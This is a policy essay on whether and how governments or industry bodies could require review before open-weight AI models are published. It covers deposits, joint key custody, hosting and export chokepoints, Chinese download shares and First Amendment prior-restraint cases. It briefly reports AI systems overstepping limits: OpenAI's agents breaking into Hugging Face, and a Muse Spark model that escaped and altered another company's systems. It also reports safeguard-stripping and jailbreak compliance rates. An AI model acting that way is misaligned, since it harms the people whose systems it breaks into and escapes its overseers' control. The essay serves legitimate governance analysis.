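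In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) lists testing and auditing among five principles for legislation. Scripps News reports that government agencies or third parties would run the mandatory tests. The power to block releases comes from his June essay. Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, quotes him as writing that the release of models that fail to meet high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". Only blocking would work for open-weight models, because they cannot be recalled once released.

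Congress does not seem close to acting on any of this. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside his own company. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, of seeking rules to lock in its own dominance.

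An industry body run by closed developers would face the same suspicion. Hassabis would give open-source representatives seats on the board and have independent experts lead it. But the body would also hold unreleased models from every leading company, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects this would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones. For now, outside evaluators see a model only with its developer's permission, usually given one release at a time and under a nondisclosure agreement.

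The Manhattan Institute has the opposite worry, that American companies publish too little. These companies want an antitrust exemption so they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation (training a model to imitate a rival's better one). The think tank proposes granting it to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent evaluation. This is the only one of the plans that offers developers something they want in exchange for review. But the schedule could put pressure on the evaluators, because failing a model would put the company behind. A company that turned down the exemption could also publish without review.

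### The European Union: notice without permission

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs well ahead, the notice can arrive before training ends. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially important for models that developers plan to publish openly, because compliance may be harder to ensure after release.

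The developer must evaluate the model, test it against attack and reduce the risks it finds, but it may publish it without the Commission's approval and does not have to wait after giving notice.

Article 53 of the Act relaxes the rules for a developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights and information about its architecture and use. The developer need not prepare certain technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but it must still respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, so developers of the most capable open models have the same duties as developers of closed ones. The reported American exemption did not distinguish between models that pose systemic risk and other open models.

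The Commission can ask a developer under Article 93 to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine one that does not comply. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems rather than for models. Withdrawal means keeping a system from reaching the market, and recall means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it.

Withdrawing weights is fairly simple. The developer deletes its download page, stops offering the model through its own service and tells hosting companies to do the same. In a recall, the Commission could ask the developer to revoke the licence where the terms allow, warn known users and publish a safer replacement, but the developer cannot get back copies that people have already downloaded. The power to restrict availability would be most useful before the upload, when the Commission may already have the developer's notice, but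 the Act sets out no procedure for refusing a first release.

### China: filing for services

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. The provider of a service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, regulators expect providers of public chatbots to do both before launch.

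The measures apply to services and exclude organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the Chinese public. A developer that only uploads weights therefore does not obviously have to file anything, but a company that builds a public chatbot on those weights does. The rules as written do not establish a review of weights, though officials may have informal ways to discourage a release.

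Many Chinese developers also run a chatbot, so the authorities may examine a model that is available for download. That examination could come after the weights are public, and it focuses on what the service tells people in China, including political content. A model could do well on that and still be very useful to a foreign hacker.

### Whether open weights should be exempt

Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association, campaigned for open models in the summer of 2026, while some American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese ones. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Perplexity and SpaceX signed a letter of support and OpenAI joined later, but Anthropic did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*.

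Supporters can point out that open models help defenders, as well as making access cheaper and research freer. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, safeguards on leading hosted models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model run on its own servers, according to the Manhattan Institute.

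Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese open-weight models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, against 36.5% for American ones. By April 2026, models from Chinese laboratories handled more than 45% of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Delaying only American releases would probably widen that lead, and some evidence supports Hedlin's worry that Chinese models have weaker protections. In a 2025 US government evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used common tricks, compared with 8% for the American models.

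These arguments are strong against a ban or a long delay but weaker against a month of testing for the few most capable models, particularly if the government also tests Chinese models, which it can do once they are public.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but thinks the campaign "overshot its mark" when it won an exemption from safety review. In his view, the risk comes from what a model can do, and publishing the weights is a separate business decision.

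MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet through a vendor's mistake during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt version 1.2 from the testing that version 1.1 needs just because anyone will be able to download it.

Because users can remove an open model's safeguards, reviewers should remove them too and measure what the model can do without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This measurement matters more when the safeguards are easier to remove. It also better answers the objection that reviewing removable safeguards is pointless than MacCarthy's reply does. He points out that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. That is true, but the operator of a hosted model can notice the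 attempt and close the account.

Opponents also argue that a ban on a model that failed its review would be unenforceable, since the weights would spread worldwide in minutes and only law-abiding American companies would obey. MacCarthy replies that governments ban many things that criminals still do, and that most people get weights from platforms like Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, which American law can reach. He is probably right that a ban would drive a model out of ordinary business use, but he goes too far in suggesting that attackers would need those services. Meta's first LLaMA model spread by torrent, and a determined group can rent servers abroad or buy its own. MacCarthy concedes that companies and servers outside American jurisdiction are the real difficulty, and he proposes cooperating with China to deal with them. He thinks China would have a reason to cooperate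 if access to the American market depended on safety review.

MacCarthy says little about reversibility, though it may be the strongest argument for his position. If government testers miss a danger in a hosted model, the developer can still correct or withdraw the model, but it cannot recall an untested open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous. In the invented example used earlier, review was worthwhile for a model about to be published as open weights, but not for the same model kept on its developer's servers. A programme that tests hosted models and exempts open ones therefore skips the models for which review matters more.

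The exemption makes more sense if open models are too weak to be dangerous, and in August they still trailed the best American products. But that is a reason to exempt weak models, whether open or closed. The gap is also short. On cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute estimates it at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025, according to the Manhattan Institute. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, so if that estimate held, open models would have reached a similar level at hacking between August and November.

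The plan WIRED described would cover open models at that point, depending on what "frontier" means. If the threshold rises with each new closed model, open models that stay a few months behind will never reach it, even after they pass the capability level that worried the government in Mythos. A fixed capability threshold would avoid this. It should probably be lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a capability is harder to contain once anyone can download the model.

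## Making developers file, and reaching those who do not

A filing rule also relies on punishment. If a member of the industry body publishes weights without clearance, the body can respond only after the weights are out and cannot be recalled. A penalty can then influence only that member's next release and other developers.

The threat of punishment is better at deterring failure to file than at deterring harm, though, because an unfiled release is usually visible at once and carries the developer's name.

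### How large the penalty has to be

The hypothetical developer has $40 billion in turnover, and its release is worth $2 billion. If punishment for an unfiled release were 95% certain and came within three months, a penalty of about $2.2 billion would deter the release. This assumes the delay reduces the penalty's value by about 3%. The penalty had to be at least $47 billion when it depended on tracing harm.

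But $2.2 billion is still more than the $1.2 billion the developer would pay under a cap of 3% of turnover. Expulsion would cost this developer $2.5 billion in future profits. Adding it to the fine would raise the developer's expected loss to about $3.4 billion, more than the release is worth.

Most developers also gain much less from skipping the review than from the release itself. A developer that expects clearance gains a head start and avoids a small risk of refusal. If publishing a month early is worth $100 million and the chance of refusal is 5%, skipping the review is worth about $200 million, and a penalty of about $220 million is enough to deter it. A developer that knows its model will fail would gain the full $2 billion value of the release by skipping the review. Ordinary fines may therefore get nearly every developer to file except those whose models most need a review.

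An unfiled release can be hard to punish. The developer may claim that the rule did not cover the model, and settling that dispute takes longer than checking a list of filings. The developer could also have someone post the weights anonymously, then report them stolen.

### Deposits

In 1990 the ecological economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed an environmental assurance bond. A company whose project might damage the environment would deposit a sum equal to the best current estimate of the worst damage. It would get the money back if it could show that the damage had not occurred or would be smaller than feared. Otherwise the money would pay for repairs.

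An AI developer could pay a deposit when it starts training a model above the filing threshold, and lose the deposit if it publishes the weights without clearance. The review body would return the money once it cleared the model or, if it had refused clearance, once the model was no more dangerous than those already public. Because the body would already hold the money, a developer could not escape the penalty by going bankrupt or dragging out an appeal.

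The deposit can be smaller than the one Costanza and Perrings had in mind, which would cover the possible damage. No developer could deposit the cost of a pandemic, but a deposit can deter an unfiled release if the developer's expected loss from forfeiting it exceeds the expected gain from the release. In the example, that takes about $2.1 billion if forfeiture is 95% certain. The body would have to estimate the gain partly from the developer's own forecasts, which the developer would have a reason to understate.

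A deposit ties up money the developer could invest elsewhere. If it could earn 12% on that money and the deposit account pays 4%, a $2.1 billion deposit costs it $168 million a year, or $14 million a month. A company with $40 billion in turnover could afford that, but one with $1 billion in assets could not. A bank could guarantee the deposit for a fee, but would probably require the smaller company to pledge assets it doesn't have. So a deposit large enough to deter a small developer may also shut it out of the market, even if it would have obeyed the rule.

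The scheme also fails if the developer never pays, so the deposit has to fall due at a point when someone else can check. A cloud company could ask for proof of payment before starting a very large training run. If the developer has its own data centre, an inspector would have to check instead.

### Weights that nobody can publish alone

A lock on the weights could stop a developer that no penalty deters. The developer would encrypt the weights and split the key with the industry body, so that opening the file requires both parts. Inside the company, a similar rule could require two employees to approve any transfer of the weights off its servers.

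But a split key protects only a stored file. Processors need readable weights to train, test or serve a model, and an engineer could copy them while the model is running. Preventing this takes hardware that decrypts the weights only in a protected area, or a limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. A speed limit protects the largest models best because they take the longest to transfer. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At 100 megabits a second, transferring a file of that size would take nearly 35 hours, which gives security staff time to notice. The larger gpt-oss model would take about an hour and a half.

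Joint custody slows ordinary research, because engineers constantly copy and change unfinished models. It also lets the body hold up a release by withholding its part of the key. But a body that holds only part of a key is a less attractive target for spies than one that stores every company's weights.

The weak point of joint custody is undeclared copies, because training produces many intermediate versions of a model and the lock covers only those that someone has put behind it. Joint custody therefore protects well against mistakes, a single angry employee and some thieves, but poorly against a company whose leadership wants to publish. Inspectors could search for other copies, which would be very intrusive as a general rule but might be reasonable for the few models that reviewers have refused to clear.

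### Agreements with hosting sites and cloud companies

The industry body could also persuade hosting sites to carry only cleared models, but no site could examine everything that people upload. Hugging Face grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million public model pages in the first seven months of 2026, according to the company's report from that summer, summarized in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site.

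But 1.5% of those pages, or about 44,000, received 99.2% of the downloads. Among models of known size, those with more than 100 billion parameters accounted for only 1% of past downloads. Hugging Face could hold large new uploads until it had checked them against the body's list, and most of its users would not notice. This check would miss small models with dangerous specialist capabilities, so the site would also need to act on warnings about particular files.

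This would deny an uncleared model a normal launch and a large casual audience. It would also delay some harmless uploads and send some users to a less careful site. Altered copies would be harder to catch. Hugging Face lets uploaders tag a model with the name of the one it came from, and *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used those tags to count derivatives, but an uploader who wants to hide a model's origin can leave the tag out. Torrents need no hosting site, and a Chinese developer can use ModelScope, a Chinese platform. Nvidia's agreed purchase of Hugging Face adds a conflict of interest, since Nvidia would be enforcing the list against competitors of its own open models.

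Cloud companies have more power over who can use the largest models because they control the hardware needed to run them. The browser maker Mozilla, in a report described by Tom's Hardware, lists 64 or more processors in its configuration for serving Kimi K3 and says most people who have the model cannot run it. If the big cloud companies refused to serve an uncleared model of that size, few businesses could use it. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), published on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, argues more generally that companies providing access to models are often in the best position to act against misuse.

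People who don't need the very best model can get round this by running a smaller one themselves. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below. A cloud company also knows which model it is serving only when it sells access to a named one. When it rents out bare processors, it usually can't see what customers run on them, and customers with private data prefer this.

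### Members that resign and weights that leak

Under a voluntary scheme, a developer that expects a refusal could resign and then publish. The membership agreement could delay the resignation until the body has reviewed every model the developer trained as a member. Until then, the developer would stay bound by the rules and the body would keep the developer's deposit. This would not cover models the developer trains after it leaves.

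Only legislation can bind a developer that has left or never joined. Thomas would make membership compulsory above a computing threshold and let the supervising agency require companies plainly structured to evade that threshold to join as well.

A thief or leaker has no membership in the industry body to lose. Prosecution may deter an employee who expects investigators to find out who copied the file, but it won't deter a foreign intelligence service. The industry body can do more with the developer, by requiring good security and a report of any leak within hours, early enough for hosting sites to slow the spread and software owners to start preparing for attacks.

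If there is no penalty for a leak, a developer can stage one to avoid the review. But if the penalty is as heavy as the one for an unfiled release, a developer whose weights have leaked has a strong reason to hide it. It would be better to punish poor security moderately and concealment heavily, and to be lenient with a developer that reports a leak promptly unless investigators find that it arranged the leak.

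### Where export controls can still act

Export controls require a licence before certain goods or technology go to foreigners. The Commerce Department applied them to model weights in January 2025, under the Biden administration. The rule covered advanced models trained with 10²⁶ operations but exempted those with already "published" weights, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg says it also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one.

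These exemptions made sense in terms of marginal risk, since a licence requirement protects little once equally good weights are publicly available. But they also let developers escape the control by publishing their weights, and each new record-setting open model could exempt some closed ones. The rule did more to prevent theft, because it set strict security conditions for storing the most advanced American weights abroad.

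The administration changed a few days after the rule came out. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* in June 2026 that the Trump administration was not enforcing those controls. The letter that took Fable 5 offline that month instead treated access to a hosted model as an export, which Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls a novel interpretation. Handing someone a file of weights fits the usual meaning of "export" better, because the agency has traditionally looked for the transfer of something like source code, as the Harvard Law Review explains.

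Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work on open-weight models at the right chokepoints, places where a few companies control something that many others need.

The government can probably control open weights most effectively before publication, while the files are still private. A licence rule could stop an American developer from passing unreleased weights to a foreign affiliate that then publishes them. After publication, the government could require a licence before American cloud companies serve a very large model to certain foreign customers, or before chipmakers sell those customers the processors to run it. These later licences would do little to restrict a model that fits on one machine, and would not affect machines the customers already own.

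Export controls also do not cover Americans who misuse a model at home. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, makes this objection and adds that controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access. The controls also cannot stop a foreign company from uploading its own model abroad. Tech Policy Press reports that in 2026 some American officials suggested export controls on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Such controls might restrict what American companies do with Kimi K3, but Moonshot could go on publishing.

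### Thomas's registry

Thomas puts the duty on American deployers because foreign developers that give their weights away have no incentive to comply. The supervising agency would test models at public expense and keep a registry of those that met the domestic requirements. If a model failed, a company could propose a fix and pay for another test. Each company deploying a registered model would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not fine-tuned its copy to weaken the safeguards or make the model more dangerous.

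He would bar American cloud hosts, resellers and deployers from providing access to a foreign closed model unless the industry body had certified the version offered in the United States.

The registry gives enforcers a company they can pursue in American courts. It also spares hospitals and banks from testing models for weapons risks, which they would not know how to do. The attestation is weaker than it looks because a company can damage safeguards without meaning to. *Deep Ignorance* reports that this happened when a model was retrained on Wikipedia text. A company that fine-tunes a registered model should therefore repeat a few safety tests before signing the attestation.

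The agency would also need to know where each model came from. Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model and partly funded by the Japanese government, was built on DeepSeek V3. People discovered this by inspecting its configuration files, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organizations released in the first seven months of 2026 were also fine-tuned, compressed or otherwise adapted versions of Chinese models, 华尔街见闻 reports. A registry that tested only models with foreign names would miss these adapted models.

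The registry misses determined individuals and foreign companies with no American business, and it usually applies only once foreign weights are public. It might encourage some developers to file earlier, because if businesses could not deploy a model until the agency had tested it, a foreign developer that wanted American customers on launch day would have a reason to submit the weights before release. A French company might well do so, but a Chinese company seems very unlikely to give unreleased weights to an American agency at present.

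### Whether releases only move elsewhere

A rule that binds only members may change who publishes dangerous models without reducing how many there are. What happened in June 2026 looks like an example. The day after the government restricted Fable 5, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights and promised access without borders. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, presents the release as the market's response to the restriction.

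Z.ai cannot have trained GLM-5.2 in a day, so the restriction did not cause its release, but a substitute was available almost at once. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that US government evaluators called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and judged it comparable to an American model about six months older.

Lambert and Brand provide the most carefully documented download figures. They tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. A later Hugging Face report covers individual companies in 2026. Fortune (2026) gives the report's totals for Google and Meta, and *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by the Chinese trade body CCPIT, gives the report's total for Alibaba's Qwen models.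 The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* describes a Stanford analysis of an earlier period.

| Measure | Period | Chinese | American | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of leading language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million | Lambert and Brand |
| Share of all Hugging Face downloads | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | The Decoder |
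| Hugging Face downloads by company | 2026, as reported in mid-August | Qwen: 2.045 billion | Google: 418 million; Meta: 227 million | CCPIT |

China leads on every measure, but the size of its lead depends on what the researchers count. The 41% share mentioned earlier probably leaves out models by individuals or groups with no clear country, which account for about half of all downloads according to Hugging Face (2026). That would explain why the share is so much higher than Stanford's 17.1%. Qwen's download total for part of 2026 is also more than twice the 942 million that Lambert and Brand count for its whole history up to March. Lambert and Brand leave out several kinds of model and stop counting earlier.

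These figures don't measure dangerous use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download, including requests from automated software tests, but a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million people may add only one to the count. Models with fewer than a billion parameters also account for 83% of past downloads among models of known size, and few of them could help anybody build a weapon.

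Model size is a better, though still rough, guide to what a body limited to American developers would miss. In each of the first seven months of 2026, the largest new Chinese open model had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. In five of those months, the largest original American one had fewer than 130 billion. The body would have reviewed releases from Nvidia and a few others, but not the year's biggest open models.

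American releases still matter to users. Lambert and Brand found that people downloaded the larger gpt-oss model and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super roughly 17 to 20 times as much as their benchmark for models of that size. But developers seem willing to switch. In South Korea, models built on Chinese ones rose from 1.2% of new releases in 2023 to 49.3% in the first eight months of 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*. Global Times is Chinese state media, but the figures come from a Korean think tank's study, as reported by Korean newspapers.

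A rule that binds only American developers would mostly shift ordinary users' downloads to other models, such as Qwen. However many people switch, refusing to allow a model's release would still matter for attackers as long as no public model has the same dangerous ability.

A longer delay would need rules in both countries. Under Google's plan, each country would test its own companies' models and recognize the others' approvals, which Thomas regards as the durable solution. Homeland Security News Wire reports that China's standards body has started drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models. If those rules came to include tests for severe misuse, a developer refused approval in one country would find it harder to get the same model published in the other.

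## Legal limits on requiring permission to publish weights

In the United States, a rule that lets a reviewer refuse a release also has to survive in court, where the main obstacle is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are more hostile to requiring permission to publish, which they call a prior restraint, than to punishing people afterwards. But the fact that released weights cannot be recalled suggests that review before release is the better approach.

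### Why American courts prefer punishment

A Minnesota court shut down a Minneapolis weekly that had accused local officials of protecting gangsters. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned the order by five votes to four. Anyone the paper had defamed could still sue, but the state could not stop future issues. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes the Court's view that the chief purpose of the constitutional guarantee of press freedom is to prevent restraints imposed before publication.

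A licensing system, like a review of models, burdens everyone, including the majority whose work is harmless. Officials also refuse permission before the public has seen the work, so few people can tell whether a refusal was a mistake. A prosecutor, by contrast, has to prove a case about something that has already happened.

The Court in *Near* left exceptions. The government could, for example, stop someone from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 the Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Mark and Scher treat that standard as the test for what they call a classic prior restraint, a ban on publishing private speech.

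The harm from published weights may well be irreparable, but it is rarely direct or immediate, because someone has to download the model, perhaps retrain it, and then carry out an attack. If a release had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected harm could justify a review and still fail Stewart's test.

### Two cases about harm that nobody could undo

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its writer had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The government asked a federal judge in Wisconsin to block the article, and he did. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but wrongly allowing the article might help bring about a nuclear war, after which the right to publish would no longer matter.

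About six months later, a newspaper printed a letter with much the same information. The government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled, and the magazine published its article. The decision is therefore weak precedent. If the government refused to clear a model, somebody else could likewise publish a similar one.

The other case concerns Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing a working plastic pistol. In 2013 the State Department told the company to take its files down because putting them online might be an illegal export. The company asked the courts to let it publish while it fought the case. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, refused by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that files published during the case would stay online more or less forever even if the company lost, whereas the company could still publish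 later if it waited and won. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech.

This is close to Arrow and Fisher's argument for keeping a choice open. It also applies to weights, but delay may hurt their developer more. A pistol design is about as useful after two years of litigation as before, whereas a model may be obsolete by then, and its developer could lose the whole value of the release.

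### Whether weights are speech

If publishing weights is not speech, a review is ordinary product regulation, which courts rarely strike down. The dispute over whether code is speech goes back to Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Export rules required a licence to publish it, and the State Department refused one. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for him because cryptographers use source code, the text that programmers write and read, to explain ideas to one another. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. Rozenshtein (2024) complains in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people still cite the case for the slogan "code is speech", which goes well beyond what the judges said.

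Two other appeals courts went further. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code in general. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit extended that protection to object code, the version that a computer runs, when one programmer uses it to communicate with another. But both courts chose a fairly forgiving standard, under which a law may restrict such speech if it serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than necessary. The Second Circuit then upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the program did. A rule aimed at what a model can do would have a fair chance of being upheld under that standard.

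The Third Circuit took a narrower view of when code is protected speech in a February 2026 opinion, reproduced in Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026). New Jersey had made it a crime to distribute gun-printing files to people in the state who are not licensed manufacturers. The judges agreed that code can be speech, but they held that the First Amendment does not cover code that only performs a task, and they required the publisher to show that the law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas.

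Defense Distributed lost because its complaint had too little detail about what its files expressed, and the company had turned down a chance to add more. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes the ruling as a new five-factor test. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the decision helps technology companies because it confirms that some code qualifies as protected speech. Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and the Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), showed no decision at the start of December.

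Rozenshtein argues that weights are not speech because people do not use them to communicate with each other. Even an expert who reads a model's several billion numbers learns almost nothing without running the model or analysing it by computer. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise classify the release of weights as conduct rather than speech. Mark and Scher, who favour restrictions on dangerous AI, compare weights to object code and say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code. That overstates the ruling, since the court expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence of how people used it to express anything.

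A 2024 comment to NTIA led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned that export controls on weights might unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict open models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes the protection of code as a real barrier to such restrictions.

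Researchers share weights so that others can study a model and check their results. The legal scholar Orin Kerr answered a similar argument for treating code as speech. He argued that handing someone a padlock is the best way to explain how it works, but that this does not make the padlock speech.

A better argument for protection may be that people use weights to produce speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that a model's outputs are protected. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper, even though ink expresses nothing until someone prints with it. Rozenshtein concedes that the government could not ban a video game merely because nobody can read its object code, but he replies that most people use AI through hosted services and do not need the weights. His reply is less convincing for a hospital that cannot send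 patient data to a hosted service.

Courts seem more likely to treat weights as mainly functional, but none appears to have decided the question. The answer may depend on who is publishing. A university group that releases a small model alongside a paper has a better claim to be communicating ideas than a company launching a product.

The choice of tests also affects how strictly courts would review a permission requirement. A test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack concerns what the model does, but a test for harmful manipulation comes much closer to judging the content of its output, and courts are far stricter about rules that judge content.

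Even a duty to disclose can raise a First Amendment problem, because the government may be compelling speech. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged a California law that requires developers to describe their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law but warned that xAI might still win, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Requiring a developer to file information confidentially with a reviewer is probably easier to defend than requiring it to publish the same information, since the developer does not have to say anything to the public.

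### Designing a review that could survive

A legislature could assume that weights are speech and design the review to satisfy *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who ran a Baltimore cinema, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland conceded that the board would have approved it, but the Supreme Court still overturned his conviction because the law did not protect film-makers against a slow or mistaken censor. Mark and Scher think that courts would treat a review of weights as this type of administrative prior restraint and would probably allow it if it had the right safeguards.

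| Safeguard in *Freedman* | Version for a review of weights |
|---|---|
| Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either approve the film or go to court | The agency clears the model or sues by a set date, and the weights stay private until then |
| The censor must prove that the law allows a ban | The agency proves that the model exceeds a published limit |
| The court must reach a final decision promptly | One designated court hears the case on a fixed timetable |

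Merger law already works roughly like this, since the agencies have to ask a judge to block a deal. A system that treated silence as refusal indefinitely would fail. The earlier suggestion to send an overdue case to the supervising agency for another 30 days could work only if the agency then had to clear the model or sue.

Sixty days might be too long for an agency to wait before suing. In 1971 the Supreme Court accepted a limit of 14 days for customs officials to go to court over imported pictures, plus 60 days for the court to decide. The agency would have to show that its testing takes the full 60 days.

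The burden of proof is a bigger difficulty. In a safety case, the developer has to show that its model is safe, whereas under *Freedman* the government has to justify the ban. If the agency had to prove that a release would cause a catastrophe, it would nearly always lose. Congress could make the task manageable by setting the limit as a stated test score, so that the agency only had to prove that a retrained copy exceeded it. OpenAI's thresholds for gpt-oss would not work because they are undisclosed.

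Secret evidence is harder to handle. Mark and Scher write that officials often avoid prosecuting leaks because a trial might reveal more classified information. An agency that refused permission to publish a model because of a classified threat would have the same worry about defending its decision in court. A judge could examine the evidence privately, but the developer could not respond properly without seeing it.

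These procedures also affect whether penalties can be enforced. Freedman never applied for a licence, yet he escaped punishment. If weights are speech and the review lacks safeguards, a developer that publishes without filing might likewise avoid the fine by challenging the review, even if its model is dangerous. Someone who disobeys a court order usually cannot use that defence, which is another reason for the agency to go to court quickly.

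The government could argue that looser rules apply. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that Chicago did not need *Freedman*'s safeguards for park permits, because the city's decisions did not depend on what people planned to say. A review confined to dangerous capabilities might also qualify as neutral, though it would still need standards clear enough for a court to check its decisions against.

### When the reviewer is a private body

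The First Amendment restrains governments but not private organizations. Hugging Face may refuse to host any model, and a voluntary industry body may expel a member that breaks its rules on releases. A private body therefore has a legal advantage over a government regulator, but only while the scheme stays voluntary, as in the first stage of Hassabis's plan. Once a statute forbids publication without clearance, a developer can challenge the statute under the First Amendment, even if a private body does the testing.

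A private company's refusal to distribute a work can also raise a constitutional claim if officials pressured the company to refuse. In the 1950s and 1960s, a Rhode Island commission wrote to book distributors about titles it considered unfit for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission could not ban books, but distributors stopped selling the ones it listed. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The Court reaffirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech for them. Hosting sites could therefore choose to carry only cleared models, but a developer would have a claim if an official threatened the sites into doing so and weights count as speech.

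### Alpine Securities and swift expulsion

The Constitution also limits how much public power Congress can give to a private body, even where no speech is involved. A government agency has to remain in charge. Thomas, who favours an SRO for AI, accepts that its rules could not take effect without the supervising agency's approval, and notes that some courts also want the agency to be able to edit them. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit struck down the horse-racing authority's rule-making power because the FTC could not change the authority's rules. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC the power to change them.

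*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* concerns enforcement. FINRA accused Alpine, a brokerage firm, of misusing customers' money and charging unfair fees. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered it to stop and to repay more than $2.3 million. FINRA later concluded that Alpine had violated the order more than 35,000 times, and in April 2023 it began an expedited proceeding to expel the firm (AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*).

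In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that Alpine was likely to win on one point, that FINRA could not expel the firm until the SEC had fully reviewed the merits or the time for seeking review had run out (Carlton Fields, *Piecing Alpine Together*). Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before any public official had considered the case. The court let the rest of the expedited proceeding go ahead. Judge Justin Walker would have ruled more broadly against FINRA.

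The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal on 2 June 2025. The same day, FINRA proposed rules that would give firms time to seek SEC review, according to Cahill's *Supreme Court Declines to Review Alpine Securities Challenge* (2025). In 2026 a trial judge, Beryl Howell, dismissed the rest of the lawsuit. She held that FINRA is a private body and is subordinate to the SEC, which must approve many of its actions before they have legal effect.

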